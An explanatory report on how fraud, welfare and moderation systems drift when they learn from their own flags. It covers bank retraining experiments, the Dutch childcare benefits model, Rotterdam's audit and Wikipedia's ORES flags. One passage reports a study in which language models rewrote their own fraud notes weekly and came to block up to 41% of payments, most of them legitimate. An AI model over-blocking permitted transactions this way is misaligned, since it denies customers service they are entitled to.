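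The bank with 100,000 customers flags 600 of its 1,000 fraudsters and 4,950 of its 99,000 honest customers. If it records everyone it flagged as a fraudster and later adds the 400 fraudsters it missed, it will have 5,950 recorded fraudsters, about six times the true number, and 4,950 of them (83%) will be honest.

The bank also can no longer measure its own mistakes accurately. Every honest customer who scored above the old threshold is now recorded as a fraudster, so that threshold appears to have produced no false positives. If the team wants a false positive rate of 5%, it will lower the threshold until it flags 5% of the 94,050 customers still recorded as honest, or about 4,700 people. If the next month's customers are similar, the bank will flag about 9,650 honest people, a true false positive rate of 9.75%. In the bank's records, 54% of flags will also appear correct. The real figure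 is 5.9% if the lower threshold catches no additional fraud, and 9.4% if it catches all the remaining fraud.

If the bank repeats this every month and its customers stay alike, the true rate can rise as follows:

| Round | False positive rate on the bank's records | Highest possible true rate | Honest customers flagged at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4,950 |
| 2 | 5% | 9.75% | 9,650 |
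| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 14,120 |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% | 18,360 |

The true rate reaches these ceilings only if each new model flags everyone of the kind its predecessor flagged. The convergence proofs for retraining don't rule out a rise in this rate, because they assume that the bank trains on true outcomes.

Kozodoi and colleagues use a less drastic method to include refused applicants when testing a model. They randomly assign each applicant an outcome, with probabilities based on that person's estimated risk, and average the results over many draws. If the estimates were accurate, the bank in the example would count about 600 of its 5,550 flagged customers as fraudsters in each draw, instead of all of them. But the estimates come from an earlier model, so they may contain its errors. On the Monedo data, the researchers found that better testing of this kind helped more than attempts to repair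 the training data.

### Four rounds of retraining on real applications

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a bank reuses its flags as fraud labels. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They used eight months of data from a large retail bank, with more than 500,000 online applications to open an account, about 1% of which were fraudulent.

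In the first round, they trained a model on months one to three, used month four to set a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, and tested the result on month five. Each later round added a month to the training data and moved the threshold and test months forward by one, so the fourth round tested on month eight. After each test, they labeled every flagged applicant as a fraudster, along with the frauds the model had missed, and used these labels in later rounds. In each round they tried 50 versions of the model and kept the one that did best on the month used for the threshold.

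A poster by Pombal and colleagues shows that the wrong labels reached the threshold month in the second round and the training data only in the third. The model in the second round had therefore still learned from accurate records, and the wrong labels could affect only the threshold and the choice among the 50 versions. In the last round, four of the six training months still had accurate labels, but the other two contained many more recorded fraudsters. At the rates in the table above, up to 71% of the people recorded as fraudsters in the final training data would be honest.

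The false positive rate in the bank's records would have stayed at about 5%. Pombal and colleagues report that the rate measured against true outcomes rose about threefold between the first round and the last. For older applicants, it rose from 8% to 30%. For younger applicants, the paper gives 15% for both rounds, which contradicts the threefold rise reported in the same sentence of the paper.

The starting figure of 15% for younger applicants is probably a misprint for 5%. A start of 5% would give a threefold rise, and it fits the paper's chart, whose axis is marked from 5% to 30%. A start of 15% would also put the overall rate above 8% in a round where every label was accurate and the threshold was meant to give 5%. If the correct figure is 5%, the gap between the age groups widened from 3 percentage points to 15.

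Neither group ended below 15%, so the overall rate must have been at least that high. This is fairly close to the 18.5% ceiling, which suggests that each model mostly kept flagging the kinds of people its predecessor had flagged.

### Why the gap between age groups grew

Pombal and colleagues mention that fraudsters who open accounts tend to impersonate older people, who can usually borrow more. This may help explain why honest older applicants started with a higher false positive rate. When the bank records these wrongly flagged applicants as fraudsters, its data make older people look even more likely to commit fraud, and the next model trained on that data may flag more of them.

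Wrong fraud labels can widen or narrow the gap between groups in how often honest people are flagged, depending on whose labels are wrong. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* by adding invented groups to the same kind of bank data. In one test, two groups had equal fraud rates, and the researchers relabelled random honest members of one group as fraudsters until its recorded rate was double the other's. Models trained on these labels wrongly flagged more people from that group. In another test, one group really did have twice the fraud rate, and the researchers relabelled some of its fraudsters as honest to make the recorded rates equal. Models trained on those labels tended to treat the two groups' honest members equally.

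In the retraining experiment, Pombal and colleagues also tried a common fairness remedy. They set a separate threshold for each age group to produce equal false positive rates in the month used to set the thresholds. The gap in the true rates still tended to widen as wrong labels built up, probably because this method equalizes rates only among people whom the bank records as honest. If the bank has already mislabelled 8% of honest older applicants and 5% of honest younger ones, a measured rate of 5% in both groups can mean true rates of 12.6% and 9.75%.

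The researchers then tried dropping the oldest training data, which many companies do to save storage and computing time. This seemed to bring the measured rate closer to the true one but widen the gap between the age groups. The result is a little surprising because the oldest records were the accurate ones, but the paper doesn't explain it or give figures for this test.

### What was real and what was simulated

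The applications, applicants' ages and fraud outcomes in the retraining experiment came from the bank, but the researchers simulated the decisions and the retraining. Each wrong label came from a mistake by one of the models, which makes the experiment more realistic than those that flip labels with a fixed probability. But the applicants couldn't react to a simulated refusal, so the experiment isolates the effect of the labels from any change in how people behave.

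The experiment was short and covered only one bank. The paper reports no margins of error and no parallel run with accurate labels, so we can't tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway as the applicants changed over eight months. In the first round, when all labels were accurate, the false positive rates in the threshold month and the test month differed only slightly, so the change in applicants probably had little effect. The paper also doesn't explain how the bank learned whether the applications it had refused were fraudulent. If it recorded them all as fraud, some of the "true" outcomes are wrong too.

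Pombal and colleagues ran a separate experiment on fraudsters who adapt, in which much more of the data was artificial. They divided the applications into two invented groups with the same size and fraud rate. They added two invented features that made fraud easy to spot in one group during the six training months. In the two test months these features became useless, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to hide the signs.

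The researchers' 50 models caught less fraud after the fraudsters adapted, and their false positive rates for the two groups became less equal. They also did worse than models trained without the invented features, because they had relied on the easy clues in those features and neglected useful patterns in the real data. A bank would have chosen from the five models that looked best before the fraudsters adapted, but these were neither the most accurate nor the fairest afterwards. The researchers chose how the fraudsters adapted, and they acknowledge that a different change could have done more or less damage. The experiment involved no retraining, so it shows that adaptation by fraudsters can make a model less fair even if the bank never records an honest person as a fraudster.

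### When investigators check the alerts

If an investigator can find out the truth about a flagged customer, the bank doesn't have to guess. But investigators who check 100 customers a day would need 56 days to check all 5,550 flagged in the example.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how labels from investigators differ from labels that arrive later, using more than 75 million online card payments. Investigators' feedback contains a much higher proportion of fraud but covers only cards that the current model found suspicious. The delayed labels cover all payments, and in the main experiments they arrived after a week. The researchers compared several ways of training on these labels. The results for 2014–15 were:

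| Training data | Share of alerts that were fraud | Ranking of all payments (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for feedback and delayed labels, averaged | 77% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 0.87 |
| True labels for every payment in the past week | 63% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. No real bank could have the labels in the third row, because investigators would have to check every payment at once.

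The model trained only on feedback produced better alerts than the one trained with correct labels for every recent payment, but it was the worst at ranking payments overall. It had learned to separate frauds from false alarms among suspicious payments, but its training data included few ordinary ones. Poor overall ranking might matter more to a bank that flags 5% of its customers than to one that checks only the 100 riskiest cards.

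The standard correction for biased samples reduced the feedback-only model's share of correct alerts from 73% to 68%. The riskiest payments were the most likely to enter the sample, so the correction gave less weight to the frauds the model needed to learn from.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues didn't track false positives over time, so their results don't show whether false positives gradually increase. But once an investigator has corrected a false alarm, training the next model on it can't make that model more likely to flag similar people.

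### How common the practice is

Pombal and colleagues call reusing flags as fraud labels "common practice" but cite no survey. The Feedzai employees among them were in a good position to know, and Kozodoi and colleagues' remark about credit scoring is consistent with their claim. But the IMVU essay describes blocked payments disappearing from the data, and card-fraud teams check at least some of their alerts. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many banks use each method.

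Fraud records can also be wrong in the opposite direction. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes fraudsters who open accounts to test a detection system and then abandon them. These accounts may look fraudulent, but the fraudsters never do anything with them that would justify action, so the company may record them as honest. If a model correctly flags one of these mislabeled accounts, the flag counts as a false positive, which inflates the measured false positive rate. A bank with both problems can't tell from its records alone whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

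### Related work since 2022

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the retraining experiment on another bank's data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence their own outcomes, cites Pombal and colleagues for their taxonomy of data bias. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) tests ways to repair wrong labels in a realistic fraud dataset, but it injects the errors at a preset rate for each group, so one model's output does not affect the next model. Researchers without access to a bank's data could try the experiment on the artificial account-opening data that Jesus and colleagues published.

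The closest recent evidence is *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), which replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Of the 16,140 payments, 5% were fraudulent. The sample included all the confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so its percentages don't describe Coinbase's normal traffic. Language models rated the risk of each payment from 1 to 5 and blocked those rated 4 or 5.

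In one test, each language model also kept written notes on how to recognize fraud and rewrote them every week. The notes drew on frauds it had missed and on borderline payments it had allowed. They couldn't draw on the true outcomes of payments it had blocked, because the replay treated those as unknown. The share of payments blocked rose sharply for all three models:

| Language model | Without notes | With weekly notes |
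|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% |

Even if GPT-5.4 had caught every fraud, at least 88% of the payments it blocked when it had the notes would have been legitimate. This resembles the IMVU problem, in which missed fraud is visible but wrongful blocks are not. It doesn't replicate the result of Pombal and colleagues, because the blocked payments never became fraud labels. The figures are averages over nine weeks, so they don't show whether blocking kept increasing. The researchers also deliberately gave the models no instructions to check their notes against legitimate payments.

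Tan and colleagues got much lower rates, between 4.6% and 6.4%, when a separate program tested each proposed rule against past outcomes before the rule took effect. The program could also approve rules that released payments rated 4. No data showed how many of those were fraudulent, so the program estimated the risk from similar payments rated 3, which the system had allowed.

They also tested a conventional fraud model that they retrained monthly, using only payments whose true outcomes were known. When the retrained model and a version without retraining were each set to block 5% of payments, the retrained model's precision was 4.2 percentage points higher, so it blocked fewer legitimate payments. This fits the view that the rise Pombal and colleagues found came mainly from the wrong labels.

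## Investigations of welfare fraud systems

Two Dutch welfare systems selected people for investigation and later learned from the results, the kind of loop that the retraining experiments simulated. Official documents and investigators' tests show that both systems singled out people with low incomes and people with a migrant background. This evidence doesn't show whether either system became harsher toward these groups over time, because nobody has published a comparison of successive versions of either model.

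### What the Dutch benefits model scored

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents who received too much must repay the excess. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that about 583,000 households receive the benefit. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency used a "risk classification model" to choose which new or changed applications for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check by hand.

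Amnesty's report led a member of parliament to demand details of the model. A month later, the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) supplied many of them in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Every month the model scored each pending application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. For childcare benefit, the features included the applicant's income, benefit debts and number of children, the distance between home and childcare, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether they had Dutch nationality.

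An error could be an honest mistake, so a high score didn't mean fraud. In practice, the agency often failed to distinguish mistakes from fraud. The parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) concluded that Dutch benefits policy no longer distinguished between the two, and that people who made small mistakes were labelled fraudsters.

Like the card-fraud system with its daily quota of alerts, the model had no fixed threshold. The agency sent caseworkers as many of the riskiest applications as they could handle that month, so the same score could lead to a manual check in one month and not in the next. This is classification drift, but the cutoff could move in either direction.

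### What "self-learning" meant

Amnesty International describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that changes how it works "independently and autonomously". The ministry described something closer to ordinary retraining in its second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), sent on 8 December. Analysts and enforcement staff chose the features. They regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the model recalculated each feature's weight and cut-off values. The results could differ from month to month.

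The first training examples were mostly applications that caseworkers had already checked by hand, including some from a forerunner of the agency's fraud register. Later examples included applications that the model had selected, so the feedback loop is documented. Others came from random checks, which would have limited the bias, but the ministry did not say in its letters how many.

A third group of training examples came from people on a watch list. The agency had manually added about half of the people in its fraud register to this list, and the ministry couldn't say why the agency had chosen some and not others. Caseworkers then checked every application these people made, often for years. The agency used the results to train the model, so someone's unexplained suspicion could determine which cases the model learned from.

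The best evidence of change over time concerns nationality, and it points to less suspicion of applicants without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, this feature mattered less each year because the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The model could receive these examples because the agency recorded correct applications as well as incorrect ones, whereas the police in the urn model counted only the crimes they found. The ministry suggests that applicants may also have made fewer mistakes once the agency's website offered more help in other languages. The agency dropped the feature for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for housing benefit after April 2019.

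But that doesn't prove that the scores of non-Dutch applicants fell. The Ministerie van Financiën later acknowledged in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that another feature was also linked to nationality. This feature measured how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number, and its stated purpose was to determine how long they had been in the country. The features also interacted, so when analysts removed one, the effects of others changed. The ministry therefore says it can't state how any single feature affected the scores over time.

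### Unanswered letters and wrong labels

Caseworkers made the final decision on every application, but until late 2019 they applied the rules very strictly. A family could lose the entire benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that the agency also cut benefits wrongly when it failed to record documents that people had sent in. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while existing recipients kept their old benefit but had to wait for any increase.

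The agency later examined how caseworkers had handled these checks. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of people the agency had checked because they received large amounts.

| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
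|---|---|---|
| Caseworker requested documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Caseworker sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Applicant objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Agency granted the objection or revision | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Caseworker added a "treat differently" mark | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

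The sample included 100 childcare applications that the agency stopped after the model had selected them. Caseworkers had requested documents in 92 cases and received no reply or an incomplete one in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of the 88, although the law required one before they could stop the benefit.

The agency trained the model on caseworkers' conclusions, so these cases probably entered the training data as incorrect applications. If so, the model partly learned to predict who wouldn't answer a letter. People who struggle with official Dutch could then get higher scores even if they were entitled to the benefit.

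People who contested a decision about a childcare application selected by the model succeeded in about two thirds of the sampled cases. Some may have won by sending in missing documents, so the original decisions weren't necessarily careless. People filed 3,700 objections over the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected, or about one for every 25. The published accounts don't cover whether the agency corrected its training data after someone won.

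Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected cases. That figure may overstate the system's precision, because it counts every wrongly stopped benefit as a correct flag. Caseworkers investigated and cleared many people, so the agency's records were better than those of the bank that recorded every flagged person as a fraudster, but the agency's records could still contain many wrong labels.

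The "treat differently" mark could affect people without any retraining, because it sent every later application or change by that person to a caseworker. Among the sampled childcare applications, caseworkers added the mark after 39% of model-selected cases and 31% of the others. It rarely led to more requests for documents, with only 7 among the 233 marked applicants selected by the model. The agency has since deleted all marks more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding them.

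### What happened to the families

Amnesty International describes parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature. If the agency had labelled parents fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which meant they could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families were more likely to owe that much because they received larger benefits, so this fixed rule was biased against them without any drift.

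The agency falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and some families lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. The model was only one of several ways people came under investigation. Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After one fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The model selected more than 80,000 people across the two benefits, and by January 2024 the government had recognized about 5,500 of them as victims of the childcare scandal.

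### What the inquiries found

The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authorities. The government told Amnesty International that the authority hadn't found that caseworkers stopped benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to face an investigation. The two positions are compatible, because a caseworker could treat every file alike and still receive too many files from one group.

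The ministry then compared the roughly 79,000 people checked between 2014 and 2019 with all benefit recipients. People who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality were overrepresented. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that, for childcare benefit, 23% of the selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. Their average welfare payment was €1,172, compared with €123 for all recipients.

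The ministry points out that part of the overrepresentation is to be expected, since people with low incomes receive the largest benefits. These figures pool six years, so they can't show a trend. An earlier analysis covered the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit in a single month of 2019. The ministry presumed that other months would look similar. If that is right, the bias was fairly stable.

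In the 2022 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën also corrected its 2021 statement to parliament that the agency's group fraud investigations didn't use the model. It reported that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators. This could have created a second loop, in which a high score led to an investigation whose result then trained the model, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores for joint projects with other organizations hadn't directly led to benefit cuts.

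The agency's 2024 study found no sign that caseworkers treated model-selected people more harshly than people in other checks. Two outside professors reviewed its design and results. However, the researchers had put equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits into both groups, so they could compare how caseworkers reached those outcomes but not how often each occurred. The comparison group for housing benefit was also unsuitable because caseworkers had often checked those people shortly before. Both groups had been picked out as high-risk, so the study provides little evidence about the disadvantage of being selected at all.

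### The Rotterdam audit

In Rotterdam, the city government used a model from 2017 to 2021 to look for violations among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. As in the national case, the violations included honest mistakes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file, its source code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The model combined 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores each year.

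The journalists tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time. For example, they made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if their score was high enough to be in the top 10% of scores for the original data. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as otherwise identical men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

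These tests show how the model treated different people, but not whether the differences were justified. If one group did break the rules more often, an accurate model would also flag it more often. The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so Lighthouse couldn't compare error rates between groups.

The way the training records were selected is another reason for doubt. They came from random checks, anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups, and investigations of people the model itself had selected. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. This difference alone wouldn't change who got investigated, because the city ranked people by score, and the order could stay the same even if every score was too high. The order would change if the city had used different methods to find cases in different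 groups.

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks men at random, so 20% of the men in its records are violators. It checks women only after a tip, and 60% of those women are violators. A model trained on these records could rate women as three times as risky as men. If the city then investigates more women because of their scores, it will find that many of them followed the rules, and retraining on those results could shrink the error. Lighthouse warns that a biased model can reinforce its own bias through more targeting, but whether that happened in Rotterdam depends on how the city recorded and used the new cases.

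The number of young people in the training data doesn't fit a simple runaway loop. Being young raised a person's score, yet only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. If the model kept flagging young people for investigation and the city kept adding the results to the data, their number should have grown. Perhaps the city investigated few of them, or left recent cases out of the data. The model's scores for young people were based on very little evidence.

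Rotterdam retrained the model every year and says it changed the set of inputs four times. About 70% of the inputs in the 2020–21 version had also been in the 2017–18 version. These changes almost certainly altered some people's labels, but Lighthouse tested only the last version, so its audit establishes a bias at one point in time. The city stopped using the model in 2021. It accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had indicated the same.

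### The case for and against risk scoring

The agencies' main argument is that they can't check everyone. The Dutch benefits agency says in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* that it receives far too many applications and changes to review them all by hand, so it needs some way to choose which ones to check. It also wanted to catch errors early, before people built up large debts. That aim is reasonable, but the ministry concedes that the checks often led to large debts because the rules were so strict.

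Choosing people at random would burden honest people too. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found its model 50% more accurate than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". If the city's figure is right and 21% of recipients have broken a rule, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 violators and burden about 790 innocent people. The same number of checks chosen by the model would find about 315 violators and burden about 685 innocent people, 105 fewer, but would concentrate that burden on groups such as young people and those with poor Dutch.

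The agencies also stress that a human made the final decision. The Dutch caseworkers didn't know the score or why the model had selected an application, so a high score couldn't bias them. But they didn't know which part of the application looked wrong either, and some asked for complete documentation covering a long period. Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers apply unreasonable rules or treat an applicant's silence as proof of error.

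Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects risk scoring in welfare, policing and migration altogether. It draws on academic research and on cases from nine countries, including Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Amnesty argues that governments train these models on records shaped by past discrimination, so the models inevitably reproduce and compound it. It treats performative effects, where predictions help shape what they predict, as a form of stereotyping built into the systems. Amnesty also argues that more data can't solve the problem, because the bias comes from society and from what governments choose to look for.

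The Dutch evidence does not establish that the bias inevitably compounds. The nationality feature lost weight as more data came in, and nobody has shown that the overall bias grew. Amnesty has a stronger point about the choice of target. An agency that looks for mistakes in benefit applications will mostly investigate people who need benefits, however good its data are.

Amnesty also objects to using random samples as the "ground truth" for building such models. The Dutch case gives one reason for caution. A random sample removes the bias in who gets checked, but caseworkers still decide who counts as having broken the rules. If they stop someone's benefit over an unanswered letter, that person is wrongly labeled as a rule-breaker, even if the agency picked them at random.

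The Dutch agency began developing a replacement system in 2020 and decided that reusing old cases as training examples was undesirable. The new system instead selected applications by fixed signs of confusion, such as a rent figure that changed three times in quick succession, and caseworkers told people why they had been selected. The agency tested it on 500 housing benefit applications in 2021. Fixed rules can still be unfair, but they can't drift by learning from their own results. By December 2024 the agency was running a second pilot of a new selection model for housing benefit and hadn't yet decided when to put it into regular use.

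### Comparing old and new versions

A low success rate doesn't prove that a fraud model has drifted, because precision also depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of the cases a model flags turn out to be fraud, the model does five times better than random selection when 2% of recipients commit fraud, but no better when 10% do.

Investigators could test for drift by scoring the same set of applications with each dated version of a model. If the model had become harsher toward one group, that group's scores would rise relative to everyone else's from version to version. Lighthouse's method of changing one characteristic at a time would also show which characteristics had gained weight. Investigators would also need the number of people selected each month, because a change in staffing could change who got checked even if the scores stayed the same.

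*Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor KOT door de jaren heen*, published by the Dutch government, lists the features that the childcare model used each year from 2014 to 2019. The number of people registered at the applicant's address was a feature in all six years, while the number of changes to the payment method was a feature in only two. The list doesn't give the features' weights, which could have differed greatly from year to year.

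## Evidence from content moderation and account bans

Content moderation researchers have, at least once, compared one version of a model with a later one, which the welfare investigators couldn't do. They reran texts through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, more than two years after it first scored them, and it rated about half as many toxic. Wrongful account bans at Meta, Discord and Google drew far more attention in 2026. The companies mostly blamed faults and false alarms, and nobody appears to have published the error rates over time needed to detect gradual drift.

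### From a judgement on a post to a judgement on a person

Strikes are the most direct way a judgement on one post can affect the whole account. They last a year on Facebook and Instagram, so a wrongful removal in January can still count against someone in December.

If the platform also uses strikes to judge new posts, the resulting feature loop can make wrongful bans much more common. Suppose harmless users get an average of one wrongful strike a year, at random, and the platform closes an account after five strikes. About 370 of every 100,000 users would lose their accounts within a year. If the first strike doubles the rate of later ones and users keep posting the same things, the number rises to about 3,100.

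Human moderators rely on reputation too. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) describes the signals that help moderators decide whom to check, such as karma scores on Reddit or, on Wikipedia, whether an editor has an account and a profile page. These signals are somewhat informative, because new and anonymous users do break rules more often. But moderators who mostly check newcomers will mostly catch newcomers and will miss established users who do the same things. The researchers call this "overprofiling". They also cite evidence that newcomers are less likely to keep contributing after a moderator removes their work, especially if nobody explains why. Their departure could start a sampling loop.

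Penalties can also spread between linked services. In November 2026, developer Ed Andersen said that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that, according to Andersen, the freeze then stopped his advertising account and suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays creators. Penalties may also spread between people. In donn's forum thread *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, one commenter describes getting a year of restrictions because of illegal material in a group they rarely looked at. Both stories come from the users, but they show how a label can change without any new judgement of what the person posted.

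### How moderators' decisions become training labels

Past moderation decisions provide labeled examples with little extra work. Most research on predicting moderation focuses on whether moderators will act on a given piece of content, according to *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024). Crossmod, for example, detects Reddit posts that moderators are likely to remove. It uses decisions from many communities to help those with little data of their own, according to *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026).

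A label based on a moderator's decision records what the moderator did, which may not match whether the post broke a rule. If moderators are quicker to remove newcomers' posts, a model trained on those removals can learn the same pattern. A tool shared across communities could then spread the pattern to ones that never had it.

An operator can instead pay people to label texts from scratch. The model then learns those people's norms, as Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) point out in *Like trainer, like bot?*. What it learns also depends on the instructions they receive. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw's labelers could mark a comment as toxic if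 it met either condition.

Researchers later used Perspective's own scores as labels, and also used them to filter training text for language models and then to grade those models. An error in Perspective could therefore shape a new model and then count as a correct answer when that model was tested. Hartmann and colleagues say this loop rewarded errors.

Wikipedia's ORES system estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. Volunteers label some of its training edits without seeing who made them. Others come from established editors, and the developers assume these are "not damaging". This is the reverse of the bank that recorded everyone it flagged as a fraudster, because here a trusted group's edits are labeled as good without a check. If an established editor makes a damaging edit, the model is trained to treat similar edits as harmless. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES was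 biased against unregistered editors and, to a lesser extent, against editors without a profile page, though they don't trace the bias to this assumption.

### What flags did on Wikipedia

TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied RCFilters, a tool that adds colored flags to Wikipedia's list of recent edits. The flags are based on ORES, which gives each edit a score from 0 to 1. Three score thresholds determine whether an edit is flagged as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". Editors who have switched on the tool see the flag next to the username and decide whether to revert (undo) the edit. The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020.

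The researchers compared edits that scored just above a threshold with edits that scored just below it, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would exaggerate the effect of the flag, because flagged edits are worse on average. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost equal in quality, but only one group is flagged, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. The researchers counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

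The jumps were large. On English Wikipedia, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance of a revert from just under 6% to about 17%. A "likely damaging" flag raised it from about 25% to 47%, and a "very likely damaging" flag from about 73% to 80%. The effect also depended on who had made the edit:

| Flag | Editor | Reverted without the flag | Reverted with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
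| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Wikipedia has moved its thresholds over time as the models changed and editors gave feedback. According to these figures, if a new "maybe damaging" threshold falls just below the score of a certain kind of edit, the chance of a revert for that edit roughly triples. The logs record when each change happened, so this classification drift can be dated.

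Automated flags narrowed the gap in how moderators treated unregistered and registered editors, from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points at the "maybe damaging" threshold and from 18 to 5.7 points at the "likely damaging" threshold. The gap would have widened if the flags had simply added to moderators' existing distrust of outsiders. Instead, the flags drew attention to edits by registered users that moderators would otherwise have let pass. Moderators treated both groups more harshly when their edits were flagged, but the increase was larger for registered users.

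But an unregistered editor isn't necessarily new. A missing profile page is arguably a better sign of newness, since most committed editors create one early on. By that measure, the flags affected newcomers more, and the gap at the "maybe damaging" threshold grew from 1.6 to 10.7 points. The study detected no such difference at the two higher thresholds. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may not have already been especially suspicious of people without profile pages, so the flags had little human bias to correct and may have added bias from ORES.

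At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones. That result is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above this threshold.

The study is good evidence that flags don't always deepen suspicion of outsiders, but it doesn't show the same for new account holders. It also doesn't show a trend, because the researchers tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES but the rate of reverts varied too much over time for a reliable comparison.

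### Fewer corrections after a flag

The researchers also tested whether flags led to more mistaken reverts. They counted it as a sign of a mistake when a third editor undid the revert. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone this way fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely damaging" threshold. The researchers found no clear effect at the lowest threshold, or for editors without profile pages at any threshold.

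The share of reverts that a third editor undid is closer to a measure of precision than of the false positive rate, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues read its fall as evidence that flags lower the false positive rate. The share can fall while the false positive rate rises, because flags lead moderators to revert many more edits. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered users near the "likely damaging" threshold, moderators would revert 335 without the flag, and third editors would undo about 10 of those reverts. With the flag, moderators would revert 502, and third editors would undo about 14.

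The share could also have fallen because a third editor who sees a flag may be less inclined to restore the edit. Fewer mistakes would then come to light, even if moderators made just as many. A later model trained on the reverts that nobody undid would treat the hidden mistakes as real damage and flag more edits like them.

The study doesn't show that this happens. The drop is only three or four corrections per 1,000 reverts, and ORES was trained partly on judgments by volunteers who couldn't see who had made an edit. The risk would be greater on a platform that trained its model directly on moderators' uncorrected decisions.

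### The same texts, scored twice

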